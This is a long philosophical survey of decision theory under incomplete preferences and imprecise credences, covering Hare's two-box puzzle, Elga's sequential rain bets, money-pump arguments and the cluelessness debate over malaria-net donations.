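Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, defend Competitiveness, the principle that a person may take an option if, however the world turns out, its result is no worse than that of any alternative. This permits taking the left-hand box, because its contents are never worse than those of the other box, only incomparable with them. Schoenfield uses the name Unanimity for the opposing principle, that a person ought to take an option that dominates the alternative. Unanimity requires her to take the right-hand box, while Competitiveness permits her to take the left, so at least one of the principles is false if her lack of preference is rational.

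If she can rank the prizes, the conflict disappears. If they differ by a dollar or less, the right-hand box is never worse and is better on at least one result of the coin toss, so the left-hand box fails the Competitiveness test. If they differ by more than a dollar, the right-hand box is better when it holds the better prize and worse when it doesn't. She then knows that looking would give her a preference, but not which one. Competitiveness gives no permission in this case, so she can go by expected value and take the box with the added dollar. The left-hand box passes the test only if she would lack a preference on both results, which requires the prizes to be incomparable.

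The coin also has to be almost exactly fair. Bales and colleagues replace it with a die, so that A goes into the right-hand box only on a six. With the two holidays, the right-hand box's advantage then ranges from −$199 to $201, and prospectism permits either box. They count this against prospectism, since in the one-box game the dollar is worth taking whatever the odds. A prospectist can answer that in the one-box game the dollar always comes with the same prize, so there is no difference between prizes for the odds to balance. Still, their example shows how narrow the conflict is. With a $300 disagreement in each direction, the dollar settles the choice only if the chance that A is in the right-hand box lies between about 49.8% and 50.2%. Outside that band, Unanimity and Competitiveness both allow her to take either box.

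### Deferring to a missing preference

Schoenfield sides with the informed self. In her example, a donor has to deliver cash by car to either a free-meals programme or a school arts programme, and he knows that neither outcome would be better than the other. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but he has forgotten which is which. As he sets off, he sees a traveller with a heavy suitcase walking east and could offer a lift. On every weighting, going east has the higher expected value. But he is certain that it will not bring about a better outcome than going west, because a lift is too small a benefit to make either outcome better than the other. Schoenfield argues that people care about expected value because they care about value. She says a theory has an "expected-value fetish" if it requires the donor to go east even when he knows that doing so won't bring about a better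 outcome. She suggests that people who feel he ought to go east may be judging his character rather than whether he is permitted to go west.

She and Bales and colleagues also reject another of Hare's arguments, that the chooser has a reason to take the right-hand box, the dollar, and no reason to take the left. Bales and colleagues describe someone whose house has burned down. A charity offers her one of two boxes. One holds a voucher for a suit shop and the other a voucher for a casual clothes shop, and a coin toss has settled which is which. The right-hand box also holds a dollar. On heads, the suit-shop voucher is on the right and the charity adds a suit to both boxes. On tails, the suit-shop voucher is on the left and there is no suit. She vastly prefers the casual voucher with a suit to anything else on offer. Each box gives her a chance of each voucher and a chance of a suit, and only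 the right-hand box has the dollar, so by Hare's reasoning she should take it. But only the left-hand box can give her the combination she wants. The example shows that people can't count the ingredients of an outcome as separate reasons. It doesn't undermine the calculation with weightings, which compares whole outcomes and also favours the left-hand box here if her preference for the combination is strong enough.

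Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, seem to weaken the case for deference. They accept that a person may defer to her informed self when she knows that self will *prefer* a particular option, but they ask why she may also defer to that self's lack of a preference. Suppose one gamble on a fair coin pays A plus a dollar on heads and A on tails, and a second gamble on the same toss pays A on heads and A plus a dollar on tails. Her informed self will not be indifferent, however the coin lands. Yet before the toss she should be indifferent, because both gambles give her the same chances of the same prizes. So a person can't copy every attitude that she knows her informed self will have, and a defender of Competitiveness needs to explain why she can copy the lack of a preference.

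The two holidays suggest why it isn't. After looking, she has no preference because some weightings favour one box and some favour the other. But each weighting also determines how much better one box is. A person who valued the ski holiday $300 more would gain $301 by taking the right-hand box if the coin landed one way and lose $299 if it landed the other. "No preference" correctly describes each result taken alone, but it leaves out these amounts, and the gain is always $2 larger than the loss. Schoenfield's donor is right that he won't end up with an outcome that is better on every weighting, but it doesn't follow that nothing he cares about favours going east.

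Francis and Gustafsson make a similar point with two careers, where the lack of a preference comes from a conflict between fulfilment and money. If a coin decides who gets which career, fulfilment gives no reason to prefer either gamble and money gives a reason to prefer the one with a bonus, so neither consideration counts against the bonus.

They also have an argument for taking the dollar that doesn't use weightings. They assume that preferences are transitive and that a chooser comparing two gambles can ignore any state in which both give the same result (the sure-thing principle). They add a third prize, C, that is worse than A and B in every respect she cares about, such as eating poison. Since A is clearly better than C, she shouldn't mind which of the two comes with heads and which with tails, and the same goes for B and C. Now take three equally likely states in which she gets A,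 B and C, in that order. Swapping A and C gives C, B, A. Swapping C and B then gives B, C, A, and swapping C and A gives B, A, C. She shouldn't mind any of these swaps, and the last arrangement is the first with A and B swapped. So she shouldn't mind which state comes with A and which with B, even though she can't rank the two prizes.

If we exchange the vouchers in the left-hand box, it will always hold the same voucher as the right-hand box but no dollar. The exchange makes no difference to her, and the right-hand box is now better on either result, so it was better before the exchange. Anyone who still wants to take the left-hand box has to give up transitivity, the sure-thing principle or the assumption about prizes that are easy to compare.

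### Two people and one coin

Competitiveness compares the boxes one result at a time. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) uses a weaker principle, Negative Dominance, which says that one lottery is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. This principle allows Hare's right-hand box to be better, because it might hold A plus a dollar, which is better than the plain A that the left-hand box might hold. The paper's case therefore also tests people who have already rejected deference about the boxes.

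Let *a* be an artist's life and *b* a banker's life, where neither is better, and let *a*+ be a slightly better version of the artist's life. One fair coin determines which life each of two people will have.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1, first person | *a* | *b* |
| Lottery 1, second person | *b* | *a* |
| Lottery 2, first person | *a*+ | *b* |
| Lottery 2, second person | *a*+ | *b* |

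Each person has an even chance of *a* or *b* in Lottery 1 and an even chance of *a*+ or *b* in Lottery 2. Lottery 2 is therefore better for both of them, so it is better overall by a principle that Tarsney and colleagues call Personal Good. But Lottery 1 always produces one artist and one banker, while Lottery 2 produces either two slightly happier artists or two bankers. If the lives are incomparable, having one artist and one banker is plausibly incomparable with either outcome of Lottery 2. No outcome of Lottery 2 is then better than any outcome of Lottery 1, so by Negative Dominance Lottery 2 is not better overall.

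Tarsney and colleagues present this as an argument that lives can always be ranked, but they also consider how someone who believes in incomparability might avoid this conclusion. She could reject Personal Good, as some egalitarians do because it doesn't account for how equal the results are. But that objection has nothing to do with incomparability, so they think it more natural for her to reject Negative Dominance.

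There are good reasons to reject Negative Dominance. Francis and Gustafsson compare a job paying $160,000 with 35 days of holiday to a gamble with even chances of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse on both counts. If a day off is worth anything from $1,000 to $4,000, the job is incomparable with each outcome of the gamble, yet worth between $15,000 and $30,000 more than the gamble. Someone who prefers the job violates Negative Dominance, and it is hard to see what she has done wrong.

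On each exact value for a day off, the sure package beats at least one of the two packages in the gamble. It beats the one with the long holiday if a day is worth less than $3,000, and the one with the high salary if a day is worth more than about $1,333. Tarsney and colleagues offer a weaker principle that fits this pattern: a lottery is better only if, on every admissible complete ranking, some outcome of it is better than some outcome of the other, though not necessarily the same outcome each time. Their own lotteries satisfy this principle. If *a* is at least as good as *b*, two improved artists are better than a mixed pair, and if *b* is better than *a*, two bankers are. A person who takes incomparability to be disagreement among complete rankings can therefore explain why Negative Dominance seemed so plausible.

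Personal Good and Negative Dominance also conflict in some infinite cases where every life can be ranked. Tarsney and colleagues construct a pair of lotteries with infinitely many possible outcomes. In the first, everyone who might exist is twice as likely to have a good life as a bad one, but every outcome contains one more bad life than good. The second reverses both the odds and the totals. The first is therefore better for each person, but the second is certain to have the better total. So at least one of the principles fails for reasons unrelated to incomparability. This makes their conflict over artists and bankers weaker evidence that the two lives must be comparable.

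Anyone who gives up Negative Dominance must also give up Competitiveness, which is the stronger principle, and with it the position of Schoenfield and of Bales and colleagues. But Lederman proves that once preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence, a standard axiom closely related to the sure-thing principle. He constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and drops Independence.

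### From a puzzle to an objection

Hare used the case to ask how someone with incomplete preferences should choose, but it can also serve as an objection to having such preferences. If Unanimity and Competitiveness are both true, no rational person can have the preferences in his example, so anyone rational must either prefer one of A and B to the other or be indifferent between them.

In 2026 this objection came up in a debate about doing good on the largest scale. Anthony DiGiovanni argues that people understand the total consequences of their actions too coarsely to justify preferring any action to another on impartial grounds. He assumes that to justify such a preference, they need a reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give the preferred action the higher expected value. Critics cite Hare, and Tarsney and colleagues, against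 the resulting incomparability. DiGiovanni replies that the principles they cite don't show which action has the better expected consequences, so they don't provide the reason his premise requires.

That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection. An argument from inconsistency can show that two options must be comparable without showing which is better. DiGiovanni also has to say which of the conflicting principles he rejects. According to the competition essay *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, he allows a comparison when one option is better on every plausible way of evaluating the outcomes precisely. That commits him to preferring the right-hand box and to rejecting Competitiveness. The arguments of Francis and Gustafsson make this a reasonable choice and defend incomparability better than his own reply does. The objection depends on the step from "I would have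 no preference, whatever I learned" to "I may have none now". Without that step, the boxes are a case in which maximality gives a clear and sensible answer.

The essay accepts DiGiovanni's reply to Hare and to Tarsney and colleagues, but attacks his premise in a different way. Suppose a researcher has studied evidence that a donor can't inspect, and reports that intervention A has better expected consequences than intervention B. If the donor has good grounds to trust her on this comparison, her report is evidence about what his idealised self would conclude, just as a doctor's advice is evidence about a treatment the patient doesn't understand. The donor is then deferring to a preference. Francis and Gustafsson also accept this kind of deference, and DiGiovanni's premise seems to allow it as it stands. Such a researcher is hard to find, though. One reader objected that experts can't trace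 consequences to the end of time either. The essay answers that DiGiovanni himself thinks much better evidence might one day make some comparisons possible, but leaves open whether anyone can rely on such an expert today.

The essay avoids depending on an expert by comparing a policy of committing to A now with a policy of gathering information first and then choosing from a list that still includes A. It argues that every later self will like its own choice at least as much as A, so the donor can defer to all of them without knowing what they will learn. This fails if a later self finds A incomparable with another option and picks that option, because it then doesn't like its choice at least as much as A. Having the later self abandon A only for something it prefers would fix this problem. But the argument also requires that gathering information have no consequences of its own large enough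 to swamp the comparison. Waiting a year has consequences that nobody can trace, and a person who accepts DiGiovanni's view of such consequences has no grounds for assuming that they are small.

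## Two bets offered one after the other

A person who makes several choices in a row can end up with less than she could have had, even if each choice is permissible on its own. Elga (2010) gives the best-known case of this kind in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, and he thinks it proves that no perfectly rational person has imprecise credences.

### A sure five dollars

Someone offers Sally two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow. The bet against rain loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. The bet on rain wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. She has to accept or refuse the bet against rain, and immediately afterwards she is offered the bet on rain. She knows all this in advance and learns nothing about the weather in between. She cares only about money, and each dollar is worth as much to her as the last.

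If the probability of rain is p, the expected value is 15 − 25p for the bet against rain and 25p − 10 for the bet on rain. Someone with an exact credence accepts the bet against rain if p is below 0.6 and the bet on rain if p is above 0.4, so she always accepts at least one. Suppose instead that Sally's credence in rain runs from 0.1 to 0.8.

| Plan | If it rains | If it doesn't | Expected-value range |
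|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take only the bet against rain | −$10 | $15 | −$5 to $12.50 |
| Take only the bet on rain | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Take both | $5 | $5 | $5 |

Each bet, taken alone, is incomparable with refusing it. Under maximality she may therefore refuse the bet against rain and, a minute later, the bet on rain. She then gains nothing, when accepting both bets would have earned her $5 whatever the weather.

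Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person would accept at least one of the bets. He supports it only by asking the reader to picture someone who refuses both. By Elga's account, Levi saw that his theory could allow refusing both and accepted this, since he saw no duty to use the same probability function in both decisions. The statistician and philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld had heard that General George Marshall called a man a coward if he would take neither side of a bet at generous odds, and replied that cowards may be rational. Still, the premise is hard to reject when the bets come a minute apart and the bettor knows about both.

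Elga chose the range from 0.1 to 0.8 only for convenience, and he notes that someone could devise a suitable pair of bets for any imprecise credence. In the urn case, suppose a seller offers the red bet for 50 and then the black bet for 45. Each price is inside that bet's range, so the chooser may refuse both, although together they cost 95 and always pay 100. She may refuse the red bet only if it costs at least 40 and the black bet only if it costs at least 30, so she can never pass up a sure gain of more than 30. If the urn held between 49.5% and 50.5% red, the limit would be 1. The limit shrinks as the range narrows, but it reaches zero only when the credence is exact.

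### Rules that take the money

The midpoint rule treats Sally's credence as 0.45, which makes both bets worth taking. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. The rule requires someone whose credence in toothpaste runs from 0.1 to 0.8 to value a ticket that pays $100 on toothpaste at exactly $45. It is odd that evidence that can't fix an exact probability should still determine an exact price.

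Sally will take both bets under the worst-case rule if she thinks ahead, as Mahtani (2016) explains in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*. The bet against rain alone has a worst case of −$5 and the bet on rain alone has a worst case of −$7.50, so she would refuse both if she judged each separately. But the two together make $5 certain. If she has accepted the bet against rain, she will add the bet on rain, and if she has refused the first, she will refuse the second too. Her first decision is therefore between a sure $5 and nothing, and she accepts. Elga had written that the rule can allow a person to refuse both bets. He withdrew that claim in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), but added that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

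Mahtani doubts that people with imprecise credences can rely on thinking ahead, because it works only if they can predict their next choice. Mahtani compares such a person to someone who glimpses a jar of sweets and has to say whether it holds at least 150. He could easily give either answer. A person with an imprecise credence is in the same position with any bet priced inside her range. If her bets were perfectly stable, there would be little reason to say that she lacked an exact credence. Someone who follows the worst-case rule can reply that she isn't choosing on a whim, because she has a rule. But then her evidence no longer leaves the choice open, and she faces much the same complaint that Elga made about the midpoint.

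Under maximality, even a chooser who thinks ahead may refuse both bets. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler proves that if she knows her own credences, will remember what she did and is certain that she will choose rationally, the worst-case rule never lets her refuse both, but maximality, E-admissibility and interval dominance still do. In his example, one function in the representor gives rain probability 1 and the other gives it probability 0. The bet against rain comes first, and the chooser thinks she is equally likely to take or refuse the later bet on rain, whatever she does with the first. On the function that gives rain probability 1, accepting the bet against rain gives her an even chance of gaining $5 or losing $10, which is worth −$2.50. Refusing it gives her an even chance of gaining $15 or nothing, which is worth $7.50. So she may refuse it, and then she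 may refuse the bet on rain as well.

Elga's argument therefore applies most directly to the rules that allow options to be incomparable. Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud have since proposed other rules for imprecise credences. Bradley argues in *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories* that, under all three, it is hard to make sense of a person who keeps avoiding uncertain odds over a series of choices, one of the patterns that made imprecise credences attractive.

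### Keeping to a plan

A common reply to Elga is that Sally faces one decision among the four plans in the table. Taking both bets is better than refusing both on every function, so maximality rules out refusing both. It leaves the other three plans open, because taking only the bet against rain is best if p is below 0.4, taking only the bet on rain is best if p is above 0.6, and taking both is best in between. A participant in an online discussion of Elga's paper says that, for a match between two teams nobody has heard of, he would turn down a bet at 2 to 1 on either team, but would take both bets if he knew both were coming.

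This is right about the plans, but the bets are offered one at a time. Suppose Sally intends to take only the bet on rain, so she refuses the bet against rain. She can no longer take both. The bet on rain is worth −$7.50 to $10, and maximality allows her to refuse it. Something has to hold her to her plan if she is to avoid leaving with nothing, and Elga considers three candidates.

Sally's own choice might narrow her credence. If she refuses the bet against rain, she would keep only the functions that favour refusing it, which put her credence in rain between 0.6 and 0.8. The bet on rain would then be worth $5 to $10, and she would have to take it. Elga objects that she has learned nothing about the weather. If choices narrowed credences in this way, someone who could reasonably wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would have to become confident of rain if he chose the poncho and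 of a dry day if he chose the jacket. Builes and colleagues allow a person to settle on an exact credence inside her range without new evidence, but if Sally is only permitted to do this, she can still refuse both bets.

Sally might instead be required to form a plan to take the bet on rain when she refuses the bet against it, and to carry out that plan. Elga objects by comparing a situation in which Sally has just refused the bet against rain with one in which nobody ever offered it to her. In both, the bet on rain has the same possible results, her credence is the same, and she cares only about money. He concludes that rationality can't require her to take the bet on rain in the first situation and leave her free to refuse it in the second. If breaking a plan upset her, she would have a reason to keep it, but he has assumed that it doesn't. Without a reason like that, he thinks "don't break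 plans" is no better as a requirement of reason than "don't break mirrors".

The last candidate principle permits refusing either bet but forbids refusing both. Brian Weatherson has defended a principle of this sort, which he calls Caprice. Elga objects using the same two situations. Refusing the bet on rain would complete a forbidden pair in only one of them, although Sally sees no difference between them that matters to her.

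Philosophers who defend "resolute choice", such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, reply that people who keep to their plans do better by their own lights than people who don't. Sally is a good example, because under maximality she may take the bet on rain whatever came before, so she can keep to her plan without doing anything that she thinks is worse. Elga's comparison shows that, once she has refused the bet against rain, she has no new reason to prefer the bet on rain. It doesn't show that she makes a mistake if she follows her plan. A defender of imprecise credences can therefore say how Sally should avoid the loss, but will find it harder to say which rule she breaks if she drops her plan halfway. Mahtani, who rejects the solution that relies on prediction, thinks that appeals to plans and sequences are at least the right kind of solution, because they leave people's bets unstable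 in general and explain why the bets fit together here.

### Judging one choice at a time

One could also deny that Sally does anything irrational. Chandler points out that she never gets to choose between taking both bets and refusing both. The principle that nobody should choose a dominated option applies to options available at the same time, so she doesn't violate it. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also think that Elga's demands on a rational chooser are too strong. They reject the requirement that a series of choices should turn out, in retrospect, not to be dominated by another series, because it doesn't help someone decide what to do now. This reply is weak in Sally's case because she knew about both bets before she refused either, so she didn't need hindsight.

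Hedden (2013) gives a more principled defence in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*. On his account, a person's options are the decisions she can make at that moment. A series of actions spread over time is not an option, so rationality neither requires nor forbids it. If Sally believes that she will carry out whatever she decides, deciding to refuse both bets is worse than deciding to take both, so she shouldn't decide to refuse both. If she has no such confidence in herself, she can only decide about the bet in front of her, and she may end up with nothing without having made a bad decision. Hedden supports this in *Time-Slice Rationality* with the view that, for judging rationality, a person's earlier and later selves are related much as two different people are. If two friends each refused one of the bets, the pair would miss a sure $5, but neither would have been irrational.

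Hedden also warns against inferring a flaw in someone's attitudes from a bad result. In a case called Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them one by one. Anyone who eats infinitely many slices goes to hell, and everyone else goes to heaven. No single slice makes the difference, so eating the next one always seems better, and a person who reasons this way every time goes to hell. Yet there is nothing wrong with wanting both heaven and as much apple as possible.

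Hedden's view is easiest to accept when years separate the choices or the person's values have changed. Sally's mind doesn't change and her two choices are a minute apart, so it seems artificial to treat her as two people. But his point about self-trust doesn't depend on treating her that way. If she can settle both bets in one decision that she will carry out, maximality already forbids her to refuse both.

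### Trading down

*Rational decision making with imprecise probabilities* traces losses like Sally's to people both ignoring every part of a decision problem they can no longer reach and choosing now by predicting their own later choices. People who stop ignoring the unreachable parts can avoid the loss. Ignoring those parts is also an assumption of a well-known argument against incomplete preferences of any kind.

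A money pump is a series of trades in which someone who knew about the trades from the start pays for a thing she could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with a job candidate who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate professorship to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant professorship to the full professorship. A dean charges him $20 for each exchange. After three exchanges, he has his original contract back and is $60 poorer.

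A person who can't rank A and B, even when one of them has a small bonus, needs only two swaps:

1. She starts with A plus a bonus.
2. She swaps it for B, which she may do because neither is better.
3. She swaps B for plain A, which she may do for the same reason.

She has lost the bonus. In the urn case she would begin with a sure 51, swap it for the red bet, and then swap that for a sure 50. If the trader uses only the red bet, he can take her from just under 70 to just over 40, so her loss again can't exceed the width of the range. But a trader with other gambles can lower her holdings further. The black bet is worth 30 to 60, so he can use it to take her from 41 to 31.

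The job candidate makes every trade because he prefers what he gets, but a person with incomplete preferences is merely permitted to make hers and may refuse any of them. So the obvious reply is that she can avoid the loss by keeping A and its bonus, or by swapping them for B and stopping there. Gustafsson tries to answer this with a principle of precaution, on which a person should avoid any situation where she might make herself worse off and cannot make herself better off. But someone who is sure she would decline the last swap doesn't need this precaution.

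Whether she can be sure depends on an assumption that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. Under this assumption, what a person may choose at a given point doesn't depend on parts of the decision problem that she can no longer reach, including options she has already turned down. So when she holds B and the trader offers A without the bonus, she may accept, even though she began with A and the bonus. Elga relies on the same idea when he says that Sally must be free to refuse the bet on rain in both of her situations or in neither.

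A person who rejects the assumption can follow a policy of never choosing something worse than an option she has already turned down. She can then swap A and its bonus for B, but she can't go on to plain A. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that Gustafsson's arguments assume an agent without a memory. Gustafsson replies to people who care about the history itself and count "A, when I could have kept the bonus" as a different outcome from plain A. If people could always distinguish outcomes this way, he says, no series of choices would ever be irrational. That is a good answer to someone who values A less because of its history. But a person can follow the policy without valuing anything differently, because she uses the history only to decide between options when neither is better.

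*There are no coherence theorems* calls an assumption of the money pump against incomplete preferences "both crucial to money-pump arguments and likely false". It mainly disputes some AI safety researchers' prediction that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences. If a simple policy protects an agent from loss, the money pump gives little reason to expect complete preferences. The claim that rational people must have complete preferences is harder to dismiss, because someone can still ask why an option that is permanently gone should limit what a person may do now.

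### Learning by choosing

Sally learns nothing between her bets, but in many repeated choices people do learn, and how much they learn depends on what they choose. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) uses simulations to test what this means for DiGiovanni's argument that people can't compare the total consequences of their actions. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code. dan.pandori chose the line of criticism, read both, and reproduced the results.

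The main simulation has ten possible interventions and a safe option that is always worth 0. Each intervention's true value is drawn at random from a bell curve centred on 0, so about half of them do harm. At each of 500 steps, an agent takes one option and, if it was an intervention, receives a noisy report of its value. The precise agent starts with an exact probability distribution for the value of each intervention. At every step, it draws one possible value for each intervention from its current probabilities and takes the intervention with the highest draw if that draw is above 0.

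Two imprecise agents start with a set of distributions under which each intervention's expected value ranges from −1.5 to 1.5. The "defaulter" acts only if an intervention's lowest expected value is above 0. The "free-picker" chooses at random among all undominated options. The simulation determines dominance by comparing the interventions' separate ranges. This rule is interval dominance, which is equivalent to maximality if the starting estimates for different interventions can vary independently.

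Over 300 runs, the precise agent earned about 661 on average and the free-picker about 670, a gap small enough to reverse with different random numbers. An agent that chose interventions at random earned about 0, and the defaulter earned 0 because it never acted. The pattern was the same in a harsher version with mostly harmful interventions and noisier reports. An agent that knew the best intervention from the start would earn about 770 on average.

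After n reports on an intervention, the range of its expected value has a width of 12/(4 + n), whatever the reports contain. The width is 3 before any report, 2.4 after one and 0.5 after twenty. The free-picker therefore narrows its ranges just by acting. It starts with eleven undominated options, has fewer than two on average by step 100, and ends with one. The defaulter's ranges keep their full width for all 500 steps.

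Both imprecise agents have the same credences, so those credences alone can't explain why the defaulter fails. It fails because it treats "neither is better" as a reason to do nothing. An agent who applied the worst-case rule to each bet separately would also decline both, since 0 is better than a worst case of −1.5. This is a good reason not to let incomparability favour inaction. DiGiovanni replied in a comment that he had never said it did, and that people may have reasons for what they do besides impartial concern for others. dan.pandori conceded that the argument doesn't favour inaction.

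The results depend heavily on feedback. In a second simulation, an agent chooses once between two actions whose values are equal and opposite, and nobody observes the outcome. Over 200,000 trials, acting on an exact best guess earned 0.001 on average, the same as tossing a coin and indistinguishable from 0. This result follows from the design, which makes the guess independent of the truth. A real donor is somewhere between the two simulations, because she may see how many people a programme reaches this year but not its effects in a century. If those later effects have a wide range and no report covers them, the range for the total stays wide however often she acts.

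A third model is meant to cover this case by letting people learn which considerations matter. A familiar project yields 1 unit per step. An unfamiliar one yields 2 per step with probability p. Otherwise it does 50 units of damage at first contact, and the agent goes back to the familiar project. Trying the unfamiliar project is better if p is above roughly 51/(T + 51), where T is the number of steps. The threshold is 0.84 for 10 steps, 0.34 for 100 and 0.09 for 500. If there are 500 steps and p is somewhere between 0.15 and 0.9, trying the unfamiliar project is better across the whole range, so the agent doesn't need an exact credence.

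Small changes undo this result. With 250 steps the threshold is 0.17, which is inside the range for p, so the two policies are incomparable. The same happens with 500 steps if the damage is 100. The essay answers that a longer horizon will outweigh any finite amount of damage. DiGiovanni grants that some horizon would be long enough, but says that nobody knows how long the real one is. He adds that becoming aware of some new considerations is far from becoming aware of all those that could reverse the verdict on an action. The model can't test that objection, because in it a single contact reveals everything that matters. dan.pandori replies that people who learn to make better short-range forecasts will also get better at long-range ones, but no simulation of this kind can support that claim about human forecasters.

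## Malaria nets or another charity

Donors can't trace the effects of a gift over the centuries. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) argues that this ignorance undermines even the seemingly easy comparison between the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) and the Make-A-Wish Foundation. AMF pays for insecticide-treated bed nets, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa. Make-A-Wish is an American charity that grants wishes to critically ill children, such as spending a day as Batman's sidekick.

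If only the near effects counted, the nets would clearly be the better choice. Mogensen took his figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, which estimated in 2018 that AMF saved the life of a child under five for about $4,480. Counting the other benefits of nets, GiveWell estimated that doing as much good as saving such a life cost $757 to $3,197. Buying and distributing one net cost about $4.50. An average wish cost about $7,500, and the day in San Francisco cost about $105,000.

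The current figures are close to the old ones. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Closing the malaria gap* puts the price of a net alone at $2. In 2026, GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* described a grant of $276 million for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which GiveWell expects to avert roughly 67,000 deaths. That is about $4,100 per death, so a donor could avert nearly two deaths for the price of an average wish. Mogensen does not dispute this, but he argues that a donor whose only aim is to do the most good, counting everyone equally, may still give to either charity.

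### Simple and complex cluelessness

Greaves's *Cluelessness* provides much of the groundwork, and it begins with a much smaller good deed than a charitable donation. Someone stops on her way home to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. A few seconds' difference means a different sperm and so a different child, and everything that child and its descendants ever do is a consequence of the decision to help.

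The philosophers G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart hoped that such effects fade with time, like ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of people affected grows with each generation. The effects are also unlikely to cancel out. If each of 10,000 effects is a gain or a loss of one unit, decided by a coin toss, the total is typically a gain or loss of around 100 units, and its typical size grows with the number of effects. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady makes the world go better.

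Greaves thinks this is harmless. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which leaving her at the kerb does. If we give both stories the same credence, they add nothing to the difference in expected value, which then depends only on the benefit to the old lady. Greaves calls such cases *simple cluelessness*.

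James Lenman, who raised the problem in 2000, rejects this use of equal credences because it relies on the principle of indifference. That principle assigns equal credence to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them, and it contradicts itself if applied without restriction. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single colour could divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red" and give red a credence of 1/2, or list ten colours and give it 1/10. Greaves answers that some restricted version must be right, because people need one to reason about an unfamiliar coin or a medical trial. The stories about the dictator are exact mirror images, so they are a good case for applying a restricted version.

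*Complex cluelessness* arises when three conditions hold for a pair of actions:

1. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one action would tend to be substantially better than those of the other.
2. There are some reasons to think the opposite.
3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is the Against Malaria Foundation. Saving children changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments are not symmetrical, because one side appeals to things like strained resources and the other to things like the inventions that more people would make. No sensible principle requires a credence of exactly 1/2 whenever a person finds the arguments on a question inconclusive.

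*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes. It is hard to show that the simple cases really are simple. Helping the old lady might make onlookers kinder, or it might encourage her to go out alone on dangerous roads, and neither possibility has an exact counterpart. But even if the simple cases are complex, the choice between charities is no easier.

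### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen's argument has four premises:

1. A donor who aims only to do the most good has to count all the consequences of her gift, however distant.
2. Possible effects on the distant future account for almost all of the difference in expected value between the two gifts.
3. The evidence about those effects is so thin and conflicting that her representor should contain functions on which AMF has the higher expected value and functions on which Make-A-Wish does.
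4. She may choose any option that no alternative dominates, which is maximality.

It follows that neither gift dominates the other and that she may make either.

The first premise applies only to donors with this aim. Someone who gives because she thinks she has a duty to rescue children in danger can ignore the rest of the argument. A donor could also give later effects less weight just because they are later, but most philosophers reject that because it makes a person's suffering matter less if she is born later.

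Mogensen supports the second premise with figures from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. On a conservative projection of how many people will ever live, cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. That implies about 10,000 trillion future lives. The 67,000 deaths that GiveWell hopes to avert would then be outweighed by an increase in extinction risk of 7 in a trillion. No study could detect a change that small in either direction. Even if the future is probably much shorter than projected, it would have to be shorter by many orders of magnitude for the near-term effects to dominate.

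A very long future alone doesn't make the two gifts incomparable. If the unknown effects on extinction were symmetric, like the stories about the dictator, they would add nothing to the difference in expected value, and the nets would be the better gift. So the argument depends mainly on the third premise, which Mogensen supports with reasons that point in different directions.

Population is his main example. When more children survive, the population grows, but parents who expect their children to survive have fewer of them. Some studies find that the fall in births fully offsets the deaths averted, and others find that it offsets only part of them. Population growth may harm wild species and strain poor countries' resources. It may also speed up innovation, and some philosophers think that additional lives worth living are good in themselves. Less malaria may lead to faster economic growth,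 though the evidence is mixed. Governments may also do less for their citizens' health if foreign donors pay for it. All of these could change the environment or the pace of technology, and with them the risk of extinction. Effects that nobody has thought of widen the range further.

Mogensen admits he can't prove that a donor's credences must be spread widely enough to include both verdicts. Philosophers have no accepted rule for how wide a range should be. Roger White formulated a rule that the range should cover every objective chance the evidence leaves open, but Joyce found a counterexample. Suppose someone draws a coin at random from an urn that contains, for every coin biased towards one side, another biased equally towards the other. The coin's bias could be anything, yet the right credence in heads is exactly 1/2. Mogensen says his argument "rests in large part on an appeal to intuition",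 and that most people share the intuition.

A critic could use Joyce's coin against him by saying that the long-run effects of nets are also unknown but balanced. But the person drawing the coin knows that the urn is balanced, and nobody knows this about the arguments over population. The donor's range doesn't have to be wide by ordinary standards to make the gifts incomparable. Suppose that a gift to AMF saves one life, and that the functions in her representor disagree only about whether the gift raises or lowers the risk of extinction by up to 3 parts in 10,000 trillion. On Bostrom's projection, each part is worth one life. The advantage of the nets then runs from −2 to 4 lives, so the two gifts are incomparable. To avoid this conclusion, she would have to claim either that the effects balance almost perfectly or that every reasonable estimate favours the nets.

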